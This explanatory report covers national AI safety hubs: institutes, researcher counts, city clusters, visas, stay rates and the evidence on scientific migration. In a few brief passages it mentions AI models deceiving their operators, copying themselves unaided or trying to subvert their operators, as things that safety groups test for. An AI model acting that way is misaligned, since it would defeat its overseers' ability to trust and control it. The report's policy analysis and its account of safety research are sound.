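# Can national AI safety hubs attract researchers? Talent mobility, visas and competition for research funding

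## What is a national AI safety hub, and what would count as attracting researchers?

A national AI safety hub is a group of researchers that a country has deliberately brought together to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. They may work in a state institute, universities or non-profit organisations, or across several of these in one city. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new institute would make the country "a global hub for safety research". Other governments have since founded their own institutes, and several also offer scholarships, postdoctoral posts, grants or easier visas. Whether such offers attract researchers depends partly on whether one counts only those who move from abroad or also those who already worked nearby.

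### What AI safety researchers do and who employs them

AI safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing serious harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that do not do what their makers intend. Much of it consists of evaluations, in which researchers give a model tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. The UK government listed four early subjects for its institute: whether a model would help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, what effects it has on society, how well its safeguards hold under attack, and whether it has abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself unaided. Other researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, or look for ways to train models to behave as intended.

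Governments often define AI safety more broadly. The UK paper's definition covers physical, psychological, social and economic harms of any size, and Australia's AI Safety Institute defines its science broadly enough to include most research into how AI systems behave, how people can steer them and how they affect society. Someone who studies bias in ordinary hiring software fits both definitions, but does not obviously work on serious harm from advanced AI. A country can therefore increase its count of safety researchers by broadening its definition, without hiring anyone.

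Four kinds of employer pay for this work. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Universities employ professors, postdocs and doctoral students. Non-profits and small firms tend to specialise. Granados Hernández (2026), writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, mentions METR in Berkeley, which tests whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour. State institutes are government bodies that test or study advanced AI. Their staff need model access, a company's permission to test or study its model, above all before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to demand this access.

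### How state institutes began and spread

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and built a small in-house research team. On 2 November, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* stated the ambition to become "the home of AI safety" and announced partnerships with the United States and Singapore. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office.

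The United States announced an institute in the same month, and Japan followed. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that all three bodies were technical, limited to the safety of advanced systems, and without regulatory powers. Because these institutes cannot give companies orders, they depend heavily on the skill of their staff, which is one reason recruitment matters so much to them.

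In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which commended the new institutes and proposed a network among them. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the US institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network dropped the word that December and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*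 (2026), an account of the network's latest meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members.

Writers differ on how many countries have state institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten besides Britain. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, includes India, which does not belong to the network, while Granados Hernández adds Germany, Brazil, Israel and China.

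Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI safety and security institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that it starts as a virtual institution, drawing on existing capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. In September, four cities were competing to house it. An institute of this kind can begin work before it has recruited any researchers from outside the civil service, so the decision to found one may be weak evidence of recruitment.

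### Four kinds of hub

A **state institute** hires researchers as public employees. It can offer them access to models and influence on government, but it usually pays less than a company would. Some posts also require security vetting, a government background check for which applicants often need citizenship or years of residence.

A **university centre** offers academic posts and doctoral training. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a British example.

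A **national grant programme**, such as Canada's, funds researchers who mostly have an employer already. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects under CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Each gets $100,000 for one year and support for up to two postdoctoral researchers, for a total of $1 million and at most 20 postdocs.

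A **city cluster** has no single owner and forms where companies, non-profits, universities and shared offices are close enough for people to change jobs without moving house. The essay *There should be more AI safety hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, and *Scaling AI safety in Europe* describes the research community outside Berkeley and London as relatively scattered. A government can add an institute or a grant programme to a cluster, but it cannot create one by decree.

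### Five outcomes that a headcount mixes together

A hub that announces 20 new researchers may be counting several different kinds of event. The table shows the effect of each kind for one person, compared with what would have happened without the hub.

| Outcome | Safety researchers in the country | Arrivals minus departures | Safety researchers in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing a safety researcher from abroad | +1 | +1 | 0 |
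| Keeping a safety researcher who would have left | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Training a newcomer who already lives in the country | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Drawing in a local researcher from another field | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Paying for work in another country | 0 | 0 | 0, or +1 if the money brings someone into the field |

Only the first two rows involve migration, and neither increases the number of AI safety researchers worldwide. Training a newcomer or converting a local researcher to safety work does.

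Much of the case for new city clusters is that they would help people who already live there move into AI safety. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that mid-career professionals with settled lives often cannot move to California, and that a shared office in their own city would let them change field. The number of researchers arriving from abroad would therefore be a poor measure of such an office's success. The essay also concedes that if researchers benefit greatly from being near one another, drawing people away from the existing centres could do net harm.

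Some hires fit none of the five rows. According to CEPA, the UK institute took staff from Google DeepMind, whose laboratory is in London. In 2024 CSER, the Cambridge centre, announced that Shahar Avin would join the institute on secondment to lead a grant programme on systemic AI safety. If a recruit already worked on safety in Britain and would have stayed there, the institute gains a safety researcher but Britain and the world do not. The hire may still be worth paying for, because government testing is a different job from a company's testing of its own product.

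### Additionality, stay rate and net flow

A recruitment scheme is a public programme that pays for researchers from abroad to take up posts in the country. Its **additionality** is the share of recruits who would not have come without it. Suppose a scheme brings in 50 people at £200,000 each, but 30 of them had already decided to come or would have found another post in the country. Only the other 20 came because of the scheme, so its additionality is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The government has spent £10 million, which is £500,000 for each additional recruit. In general, the cost per additional recruit is the cost per recruit divided by additionality.

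The difficulty lies in the 30, because nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. Evaluators of public spending have dealt with the same problem for years. HCA's *Additionality Guide* (2014), from the agency then responsible for housing and regeneration in England, uses the word deadweight for results that would have come about anyway. It treats three further corrections, all of which carry over to research:

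- Leakage is benefit that goes to people outside the target area, as when a recruit spends half the week on a project for a laboratory abroad.
- Displacement is a gain at the expense of similar activity nearby, as when an institute hires from a local university and the university's project stops.
- Substitution is the exchange of one activity for a subsidised one, as when a department drops a postdoc it was paying for and takes on one whom the scheme pays for.

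**Stay rate** is the share of foreign researchers still in a country a given number of years after arriving or graduating. If 40 foreign researchers arrive in 2026 and 30 of them still live there in 2031, the five-year stay rate is 75%. If 22 remain in 2036, the ten-year rate is 55%.

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics publishes stay rates for people who earned US doctorates while on temporary visas. Its *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* (2026) defines "short-term" as about five years after graduation and "long-term" as about ten. For 2023, the centre's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) gives a short-term rate of 73% and a long-term rate of 68% across science and engineering, and rates of 75% and 76% in computing and mathematics. The long-term rate can be higher because the two rates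 cover different people: the short-term rate covers graduates of 2017–19, and the long-term rate covers graduates of 2012–14.

A hub's stay rate is informative only after researchers' funding ends. A three-year fellowship will show high retention after two years simply because the money has not run out. The rate also counts people who stay in the country but leave AI safety, such as a researcher who quits a state institute to build commercial products in the same city.

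**Net flow** is the number of researchers who arrive in a country over a given period minus the number who leave. If 15 arrive in a year and 9 leave, net flow is +6.

A hub can recruit 20 people while its country loses more safety researchers than it gains. Suppose all 20 come from abroad, nobody else arrives, and 26 safety researchers leave the country in the same year. Net flow is 20 − 26 = −6. If 8 of the 20 recruits already lived in the country, there were only 12 arrivals, and net flow is 12 − 26 = −14.

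A negative figure does not prove that the hub failed. Take the version with 20 foreign recruits and suppose that without the hub only 5 of them would have come, while 4 people who stayed because of it would have joined the 26 leavers. Net flow would then have been 5 − 30 = −25. The hub improved it by 19, and the country still lost more people than it gained. Nor does a negative net flow mean that the field is shrinking at home, since people also enter and leave it without moving:

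change in a country's safety researchers = arrivals − departures + local people who enter the field − local people who leave it

If the net flow is −6, ten local people enter the field and nobody leaves it, the country ends the year with four more safety researchers than it started with.

### Two hard cases

An institute that hires only citizens, as the Australian institute did in its first recruitment round, has no stay rate because it has no foreign researchers to follow. It can still affect migration by bringing citizens home or keeping them from leaving. In a hypothetical group of 20 hires, 4 return from overseas because of the institute, 3 would otherwise have left, 5 come from other fields, and 8 already did safety research at home. Additionality in the strict sense is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, but the country has 12 more safety researchers than it would have had, and its net flow is higher by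 7. An evaluator of such an institute has to report returns, retention and changes of field separately to avoid missing most of its effect.

Measures of recruitment do not suit a grant programme whose recipients stay where they are. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK institute, supports researchers abroad as well as in Britain. Suppose such a fund makes ten grants, four at home and six abroad, and nobody moves. Net flow does not change, and there are no recruits from which to calculate additionality. The fund is better judged by how much of the research would have happened anyway. If seven of the ten projects would have found other funding, the fund has added three. Grants can also move people indirectly. A Canadian professor with a Catalyst Grant stays in Canada, but the postdocs the grant pays for may come from another country.

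### Five yardsticks

A fair judgement of a hub should consider how many researchers it recruits, how much of this would have happened without it, how long recruits stay, what research they produce and how much the hub costs. Research is the hardest of these to measure. Papers are easy to find, but counting them misses tests that a state institute may spend months on and report only to ministers and the company concerned. It also undervalues software tools that other evaluators adopt, which may be worth more than many papers.

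The other four can be combined to give the cost per additional researcher-year, which is total cost divided by the product of recruits, additionality and average years stayed. The table compares two invented hubs, assuming that additional recruits stay as long as the rest.

| | Hub A | Hub B |
|---|---|---|
| Number recruited | 20 | 40 |
| Additionality | 80% | 25% |
| Average stay | 2 years | 5 years |
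| Total cost | £6 million | £8 million |
| Cost per recruit | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost per additional recruit | £375,000 | £800,000 |
| Cost per additional researcher-year | £187,500 | £160,000 |

Hub B looks cheaper per recruit, but much more expensive if we exclude people who would have come anyway. It is cheaper again per year of work, because its ten additional recruits work a total of 50 years, compared with 32 for Hub A's sixteen.

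## Where do AI safety researchers work now, and why there?

National AI safety hubs recruit from a small field. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. More than half of the technical researchers among them worked for employers headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Other counts differ on the total and on where researchers are concentrated, mostly because they define the field differently.

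### How many people work on AI safety?

The September 2025 count is a list of organisations with an estimate of the full-time staff at each. It includes 620 people at technical organisations, which study and test AI models, and 489 at policy, governance and advocacy organisations. An earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300 and 100 people, respectively. The compiler of the new list used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then went through their websites. For Google DeepMind and other large companies, the compiler estimated the number of people from the research they had published.

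The list overcounts some groups and undercounts others. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge appears with 25, although one of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The list has 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member counted about 18 technical safety researchers. Many Chinese groups are missing.

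The largest group omitted is probably academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A separate project used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the project could retrieve, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, though the true number may be higher because the search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. Even so, most of the people writing these papers would be missed by a list of safety organisations.

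Estimates for the companies differ even more. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts them at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The September 2025 list has 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. Six months of hiring can hardly explain the gap. Mentat mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI alone, where the list has 25, and points out that nobody has defined a safety role, which could mean alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, content moderation or policy work.

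Replacing the list's company estimates with Olson's figure would raise the total to almost 1,400, before adding any academics. So the 1,100 is better read as a low estimate of the specialised field than as a count of everyone who contributes to it.

### Where the counted researchers work

The September 2025 list does not give locations. The table below groups the list's technical employers with ten or more people by headquarters, and covers only the two regions that have most of them. MATS is a training fellowship for safety researchers. Constellation in Berkeley and LISA (the London Initiative for Safe AI) are shared offices.

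| Type of employer | Bay Area | London |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 15 | Google DeepMind 30 |
| State institutes | – | UK institute 50 |
| Non-profits and small firms | METR 31, Goodfire 29, FAR 15, Transluce 15, Redwood 10 | Apollo 19, Conjecture 10 |
| Universities | Stanford 20, Berkeley 10 | – |
| Shared offices and training | MATS 20, Constellation 18 | LISA 10 |
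| Total | 223 | 119 |

Sorted by employer headquarters, 36% of the 620 technical researchers are in the Bay Area and 19% are in London. This method puts some people in the wrong place. For example, London-based Google DeepMind also recruits for its artificial general intelligence safety team in San Francisco, Mountain View and New York, at $174,000 to $253,000 a year, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. A Cambridge group of 15 would add to the British total.

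The UK institute employs 42% of London's technical safety researchers. Without them, London would have less than a third as many as the Bay Area. Britain's position as the field's other main centre therefore depends heavily on one public employer.

Job advertisements support this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses safety and security vacancies posted from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The UK institute posted 215, compared with 253 from Anthropic and 229 from all universities together. Six AI companies posted 645 between them, and 53 non-profits posted 440. These figures count advertisements, not hires, and many organisations fill senior posts without advertising. Over half of the UK institute's vacancies called for research skills, compared with 37% at the companies, where information security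 was the most common requirement.

Under a broader definition of safety, neither San Francisco nor London stands out. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 of them, in China to 6,772, in Germany to 2,588 and in the United Kingdom to 2,471. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Tsinghua University in Beijing published the most, and none of the top ten institutions is British. American authors are more prominent in highly cited work. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found them on 44% of the most-cited tenth of articles, compared with 18% for Chinese and 17% for European authors.

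Much of this research concerns the reliability of ordinary AI systems rather than serious harm from advanced AI. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch, for example, is among the ten companies with the most articles. The figures are more useful for estimating who might move into the field. Germany has slightly more such articles than Britain, yet the September 2025 list contains no German technical organisation with ten people. A German hub could therefore find many candidates at home if it were willing to retrain them.

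### The San Francisco Bay Area

The Bay Area stands out for its range of employers within commuting distance. A researcher can study the internal workings of models at Anthropic or at Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in this. METR tests what models can do unaided, and Redwood Research works on ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators. Berkeley and Stanford offer doctorates. Constellation provides desks in a shared building for visiting researchers and small groups.

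Newcomers often enter the field through MATS, which places them with established researchers for twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. For its summer 2026 round, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. Fellows receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, according to its call for applications. Their mentors come from all the leading AI companies, METR and Redwood, as well as the UK institute and Apollo Research in London.

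Philanthropists fund most AI safety work outside companies and universities. The largest by far is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers described above. The next largest appears in ten.

In May 2024 the UK institute announced an office in San Francisco, which it said would let it "hire more top talent" and work closely with its American counterpart. Some of the people it wanted were evidently easier to hire where they already lived than to bring to London.

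### London, Oxford and Cambridge

London's cluster grew up around Google DeepMind, which has about 2,000 employees in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* (2026). Only a small share of them work on safety. Apollo Research and the UK institute followed in 2023, as did LISA's shared office.

American AI companies are expanding quickly in London. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times its London staff at the time. *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* (RTÉ, 2026) reports that OpenAI has secured room for 544 people in an office due to open that year.

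The number of desks is a poor guide to how many people work on safety, however. OpenAI had around 200 people in London in April 2026, including sales and customer support staff, but City AM had reported about 30 researchers there two months earlier. If Olson's average of 3.4% held for all 1,344 new desks at Anthropic and OpenAI, about 46 of the people at them would work on safety. The true number could be higher, since OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the London staff would lead important parts of its research, including work on safe model development. But even 46 is about the size of the UK institute's technical staff in the September 2025 list, and the companies will compete with the institute for some of the same people. Constantin says British start-ups are already struggling with the rising price of talent.

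AI safety research in Britain has shifted from Oxford towards London. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the field's earliest research groups, closed in 2024. In April 2025 GovAI, a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross, near Google DeepMind. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the new site makes it easier to hold events and receive visitors. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30. The move was a gain for London, but researchers who relocate within Britain do not change the country's net flow of researchers. Cambridge still has its university centres and a few technical groups.

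Shared space is cheap compared with salaries. In a funding application from about 2024, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) estimated that its own staff and a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. Adding subsidised desks for individuals and new organisations would have brought the total to $2.28 million, and adding ten research fellowships would have brought it to $3.74 million. LISA's tenants included Apollo, the training charity BlueDot Impact and people who worked remotely for Anthropic, the University of Edinburgh and the Montreal institute Mila. By then, former residents had gone on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025).

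The application also gave reasons for choosing London. Like the essay calling for more hubs, it described capable local people who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. It added that MATS brought groups to London partly because British immigration rules were easier. However, LISA was asking for money, so it had an incentive to present the city well.

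### Smaller centres

Montreal has the clearest research base outside the two main clusters. LawZero, the safety non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded there, had about ten people in September 2025. In the analysis of conference papers, Mila was the lead organisation on 46 safety papers, second to MATS with 48, although generous attribution rules inflated Mila's count.

Singapore's strength is in its universities. It ranks seventh in ETO's list of countries by highly cited safety articles, with 165, though it is outside the top ten for safety articles overall. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of the 165. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation. The company gave no headcount, according to Constantin's *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026). In Zurich,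 Anthropic has rented 2,500 square metres, enough for about 150 people, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Presse* (2026), which cites the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*. The FinanzNachrichten report does not link the office to safety research.

Brussels and Washington attract people who work on policy. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, had about 50 governance staff in the September 2025 list, more than any other organisation on the non-technical side. GovAI ran its first American fellowship in Washington in October 2025. These jobs are hard to move because they need to be near officials and legislators. A country can keep a modest number of governance researchers if its government wants their advice, but this does little to attract people who test models.

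### Where fellowship graduates go

Private fellowships now train more people than the field can easily employ. An estimate from spring 2026 put the number who would complete a technical research fellowship that year at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice the size of the whole field in the September 2025 count. The estimate counts some people more than once because they do several fellowships. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other. Many more people apply than get places. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows, about one for every 220 applications.

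Most MATS and GovAI alumni seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. At GovAI, about 60% had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The others were mostly in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including technical safety, so the two percentages do not show that MATS keeps more of its alumni in AI safety.

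Employment can look less secure in a single group. MATS followed researchers who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% worked full-time on safety, but a third of the group were independent researchers, only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so succeeding. The extension was more than two years ago, and companies have grown a great deal since.

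A few graduates move to work that makes models more capable. In a 2024 MATS survey, three early alumni described their work this way. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. In the analysis of nine fellowships, an estimated 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

All these figures classify alumni by type of job, not country, so they don't show whether someone who trains in London is likely to remain in Britain. A government would need to know that before paying for a similar programme.

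### How clustering works in this field

People in the same line of work tend to cluster, or gather in a few places, because each gains from being near the others. Economists have measured such gains among inventors. In AI safety, they come from at least five sources.

A choice of employers matters because many safety jobs are short or insecure. Non-profits depend on grants, and fellowships last a few months. Suppose each employer in a city independently has a 10% chance of opening a suitable post in a given year. A researcher who needs a new job then has a 10% chance of finding one in a city with a single employer. The chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with London's five employers, as listed in the table, and to 69% (1 − 0.9¹¹) with the Bay Area's eleven. A researcher who moves to a city with one safety employer depends on that employer, and even a well-known institute can close, as the one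 in Oxford did.

Employers have plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they prefer people who can already work alone. Newcomers therefore need a mentor among those senior researchers. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably the more successful alumni, but their answers suggest that mentors help newcomers largely by vouching for them to other employers. This works best where the mentor knows many of those employers.

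Researchers who share an office hear informally about failed experiments and half-finished ideas that nobody will publish, find collaborators, and learn which jobs are about to open. This is the hardest advantage to measure, and distance weakens it less than one might think. MATS allows some fellows to work remotely, and several of LISA's residents had employers in other cities but could still work alongside other researchers in its shared office.

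**Jobs for partners.** A couple who both work on AI safety need two jobs in the field. On the assumptions above, and if their searches are independent, the chance that both find one in the same year is 1% in a city with one employer, 17% with five and 47% with eleven. Needing two jobs therefore makes a large cluster much more attractive relative to a small one. Most partners work in other fields, and any big city with a varied economy will suit them, which is one reason a capital has an advantage over a university town.

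Being near funders can help researchers get grants. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on philanthropic grants for AI safety. They have little time for each application, and they can more easily assess someone they have met or whose colleagues they know. Distance matters most for applicants without a track record, but it is not decisive, as the same funder supports both LISA and GovAI from the United States.

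These advantages reinforce one another. MATS alumni co-founded Apollo Research, which took desks at LISA and became a partner of the UK institute. Apollo now employs safety researchers in London, and some of its staff mentor MATS fellows. No single organisation planned the whole sequence.

A government can directly create only some of what attracts researchers to a place. It can found an employer, as Britain did, and a large enough institute will improve job prospects for everyone in the field nearby. It can also rent a building, which costs far less per researcher than a salary, and fund grants and fellowships. Mentors are harder to provide. A government can pay to release a senior researcher from other duties or bring one from abroad, but training a new one takes years, so a hub that opens with only two experienced supervisors will struggle to make use of fifty junior posts.

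Governments largely cannot control where frontier AI companies set up. Mike Wiseman of the property developer British Land told CNBC, in a remark Constantin quotes, that the companies' expansion in London was "all about talent", which suggests they are coming for people who were already there. An agreement on model testing may help a smaller country attract an office, as Singapore perhaps hoped, but a sales office adds nothing to safety research. Governments also have limited control over the careers of researchers' partners, because they can give a husband or wife the right to work but the local economy has to supply the job.

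## Why do scientists move to another country, and why do they stay?

Scientists who go abroad mostly say they went for their careers and for the people they would work with, while those who return home mostly give family reasons. Records of moves show that lower taxes can attract many highly paid foreigners, and that AI researchers who have settled in the United States rarely leave. Very little of this evidence covers AI safety researchers. It comes from biologists and chemists, inventors, well-paid employees in Denmark and AI researchers in general, so each finding needs some adjustment before it applies to a national AI safety hub.

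### Why scientists go abroad

*Foreign Born Scientists* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2012) describes GlobSci, the first systematic survey of scientists' migration across many countries. Between February and June 2011, the survey team wrote to 47,304 researchers in 16 countries, each the corresponding author of a 2009 article in biology, chemistry, earth and environmental science, or materials science. About 41% answered at least some questions. The team treated the country where someone lived at 18 as their country of origin, and could compare it with their current country for 17,182 people.

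The table gives the results for eight of the countries. "Abroad" in the third column means in another of the 16 countries.

| Country | Scientists working there who came from elsewhere | Scientists from there who work abroad | Share of those with foreign experience who have returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 56.7% | 33.1% | 57.8% |
| Canada | 46.9% | 23.7% | 64.4% |
| Australia | 44.5% | 18.3% | 70.8% |
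| United States | 38.4% | 5.0% | 74.2% |
| United Kingdom | 32.9% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Germany | 23.2% | 23.3% | 59.9% |
| Japan | 5.0% | 3.1% | 92.0% |
| India | 0.8% | 39.8% | 47.1% |

Switzerland had the highest share of foreign scientists, yet a third of its own scientists worked abroad. A country can therefore attract and lose many researchers at the same time. These two shares have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net flow of scientists.

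Many foreign scientists came from a neighbouring country or one with the same language. Germans made up 37% of the foreign scientists in Switzerland, and Britons 21% of those in Australia. In Britain the largest groups were Germans (15%) and Italians (10%). The United States' main sources, China and India, were further away. A new hub in Europe would probably find most of its foreign applicants nearby, unless it became well known enough to recruit worldwide.

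Franzoni and her co-authors asked people working outside their country of origin to rate 14 possible reasons for their move. Better career prospects and outstanding colleagues ranked highest. The prestige of the institution and the chance to build an international network tied for third place. Family reasons and fringe benefits ranked lowest. The ranking hardly varied between countries.

These answers come only from people who moved. Someone who turned down a post in California because of a partner's job would not be among the foreign scientists surveyed there. The low rank of family reasons therefore means that few people move to another country for their family, not that families have little influence on migration. Family ties may do more to keep capable people from moving than to make them move, as LISA, a shared office in London, suggested in its funding application.

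The same team also compared people who chose the United States for a doctorate or postdoctoral post with those who went to another country. Stephan (2013) summarises the results in *International Mobility of Research Scientists*. People who gave more weight to an institution's prestige and research excellence were more likely to go to the United States, as were those who cared most about their career prospects. Doctoral students who gave more weight to lifestyle or to international experience were more likely to go elsewhere. American benefits and working conditions deterred postdocs.

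A smaller hub might therefore do best with researchers who want good work but also care about where they live. It will struggle more to attract people who want to be at the most prestigious place, since prestige takes a long time to build. One way around this is to hire a few researchers whom others already want to work with. A government can recruit a well-known team leader faster than it can build an institute's reputation, and outstanding colleagues ranked above institutional prestige in GlobSci.

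Governments have some reason to want scientists who have moved. According to Stephan, articles by foreign-born scientists received 2.29 more citations in two years than articles by scientists who had never worked or studied abroad, other things being equal. The difference was 1.69 for scientists who had returned home after time abroad. Foreign-born scientists were also about 14 percentage points more likely to have co-authors in other countries. The survey cannot establish whether moving made people better scientists or better scientists were more likely to move. This matters little to a recruiter, who gets a strong scientist either way, but it matters a great deal to a government that pays its own scientists to spend time abroad in the hope that they will improve.

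### Why they go home

The researchers also asked people who had returned to their country of origin to rate the reasons for returning. The table shows the share who rated each reason important or extremely important.

| Reason for returning | All countries | United Kingdom | Australia | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal or family reasons | 75% | 66% | 83% | 72% | 66% |
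| Better job or career prospects | 45% | 43% | 36% | 50% | 63% |
| Better quality of life | 44% | 20% | 68% | 38% | 24% |
| Prestige of the institution | 41% | 50% | 34% | 48% | 57% |
| More research funding | 24% | 19% | 12% | 40% | 45% |
| Better pay | 18% | 9% | 23% | 19% | 36% |

Family was the top reason for returning in every country, but the other reasons varied between countries much more than the reasons for going abroad did. Australians often returned for the quality of life and seldom for research funding. Only a fifth of Britons considered quality of life important, while half mentioned the prestige of the institution. An Australian hub and a British one would probably need different arguments to persuade scientists to return home.

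Stephan concludes that government policy is very important in attracting scientists from abroad but seems to play little part in bringing emigrants home. The second half may be too pessimistic, because only people who had already returned answered the question about their reasons. The comparison therefore excluded emigrants who wanted to return but could not find a suitable job at home.

In the same survey, nearly half of the Dutch and Japanese emigrants who were still abroad said their return depended on job opportunities, as did about four in ten of those from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Fewer than one in five British emigrants planned to return, compared with more than one in three Canadians and Swedes. So people may want to go home for their families but be able to do so only if they can find a job there. In AI safety, finding the job is likely to be the harder part,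 because most countries have few employers in the field. A German safety researcher in London who would like to live near her parents may have had nowhere to apply. A state institute in Germany would give her somewhere to apply, and might bring her back without offering unusually high pay.

The GlobSci survey is 15 years old and covers neither computer science nor China. It reached only people who had published recently, and in the United States only those with university email addresses. AI safety differs from the surveyed fields because companies employ many of its researchers and pay far more than universities do. Pay could therefore influence them more than it did the biologists and chemists surveyed in 2011. Family is more likely to matter in AI safety too, since its importance does not depend on the field.

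### Are researchers more productive in a large cluster?

If researchers are more productive when they work near many others in their field, those who join a small hub lose some of that benefit. The most influential estimate of this effect comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which used patents to follow 109,846 inventors in the United States. The ten largest clusters in each field contained 69% of American inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Moretti found that inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field then produced more and better patents.

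The difficulty with such comparisons is that inventors choose where to live. Ambitious inventors may move to large clusters just as their careers are taking off, and would then have produced more patents anywhere. A city may also subsidise an industry, which would increase both the number of inventors and the number of patents. Moretti used two methods to rule out these explanations:

- An event study follows the same people before and after they move. If the cluster is responsible, patenting should increase after the move and show no upward trend before it.
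- An instrumental variable is something that affects the size of a cluster but has no other connection with local patenting. Moretti constructed his from the number of inventors in the same field who worked for firms in other cities, which a subsidy in one city should not affect.

Neither result has survived re-examination. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe (2026) explains that the event study did not use the inventors' moves, and that a proper one shows no effect. The instrumental variable was miscoded because the data were not sorted by city, and the corrected version also shows no effect. The *American Economic Review*, which published the original article, listed Wiebe's comment in July 2026. The funder Coefficient Giving had hired him to extend Moretti's analysis because it was using the article to guide its housing policy grants.

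Cluster size still correlates with the number of patents, but the relationship may not be causal. When Wiebe changed how the analysis treats uncited patents, he also found that patent quality, measured by citations, was lower in larger clusters. But he found that Moretti had underestimated how much stronger the correlation between cluster size and the number of patents is in the largest clusters.

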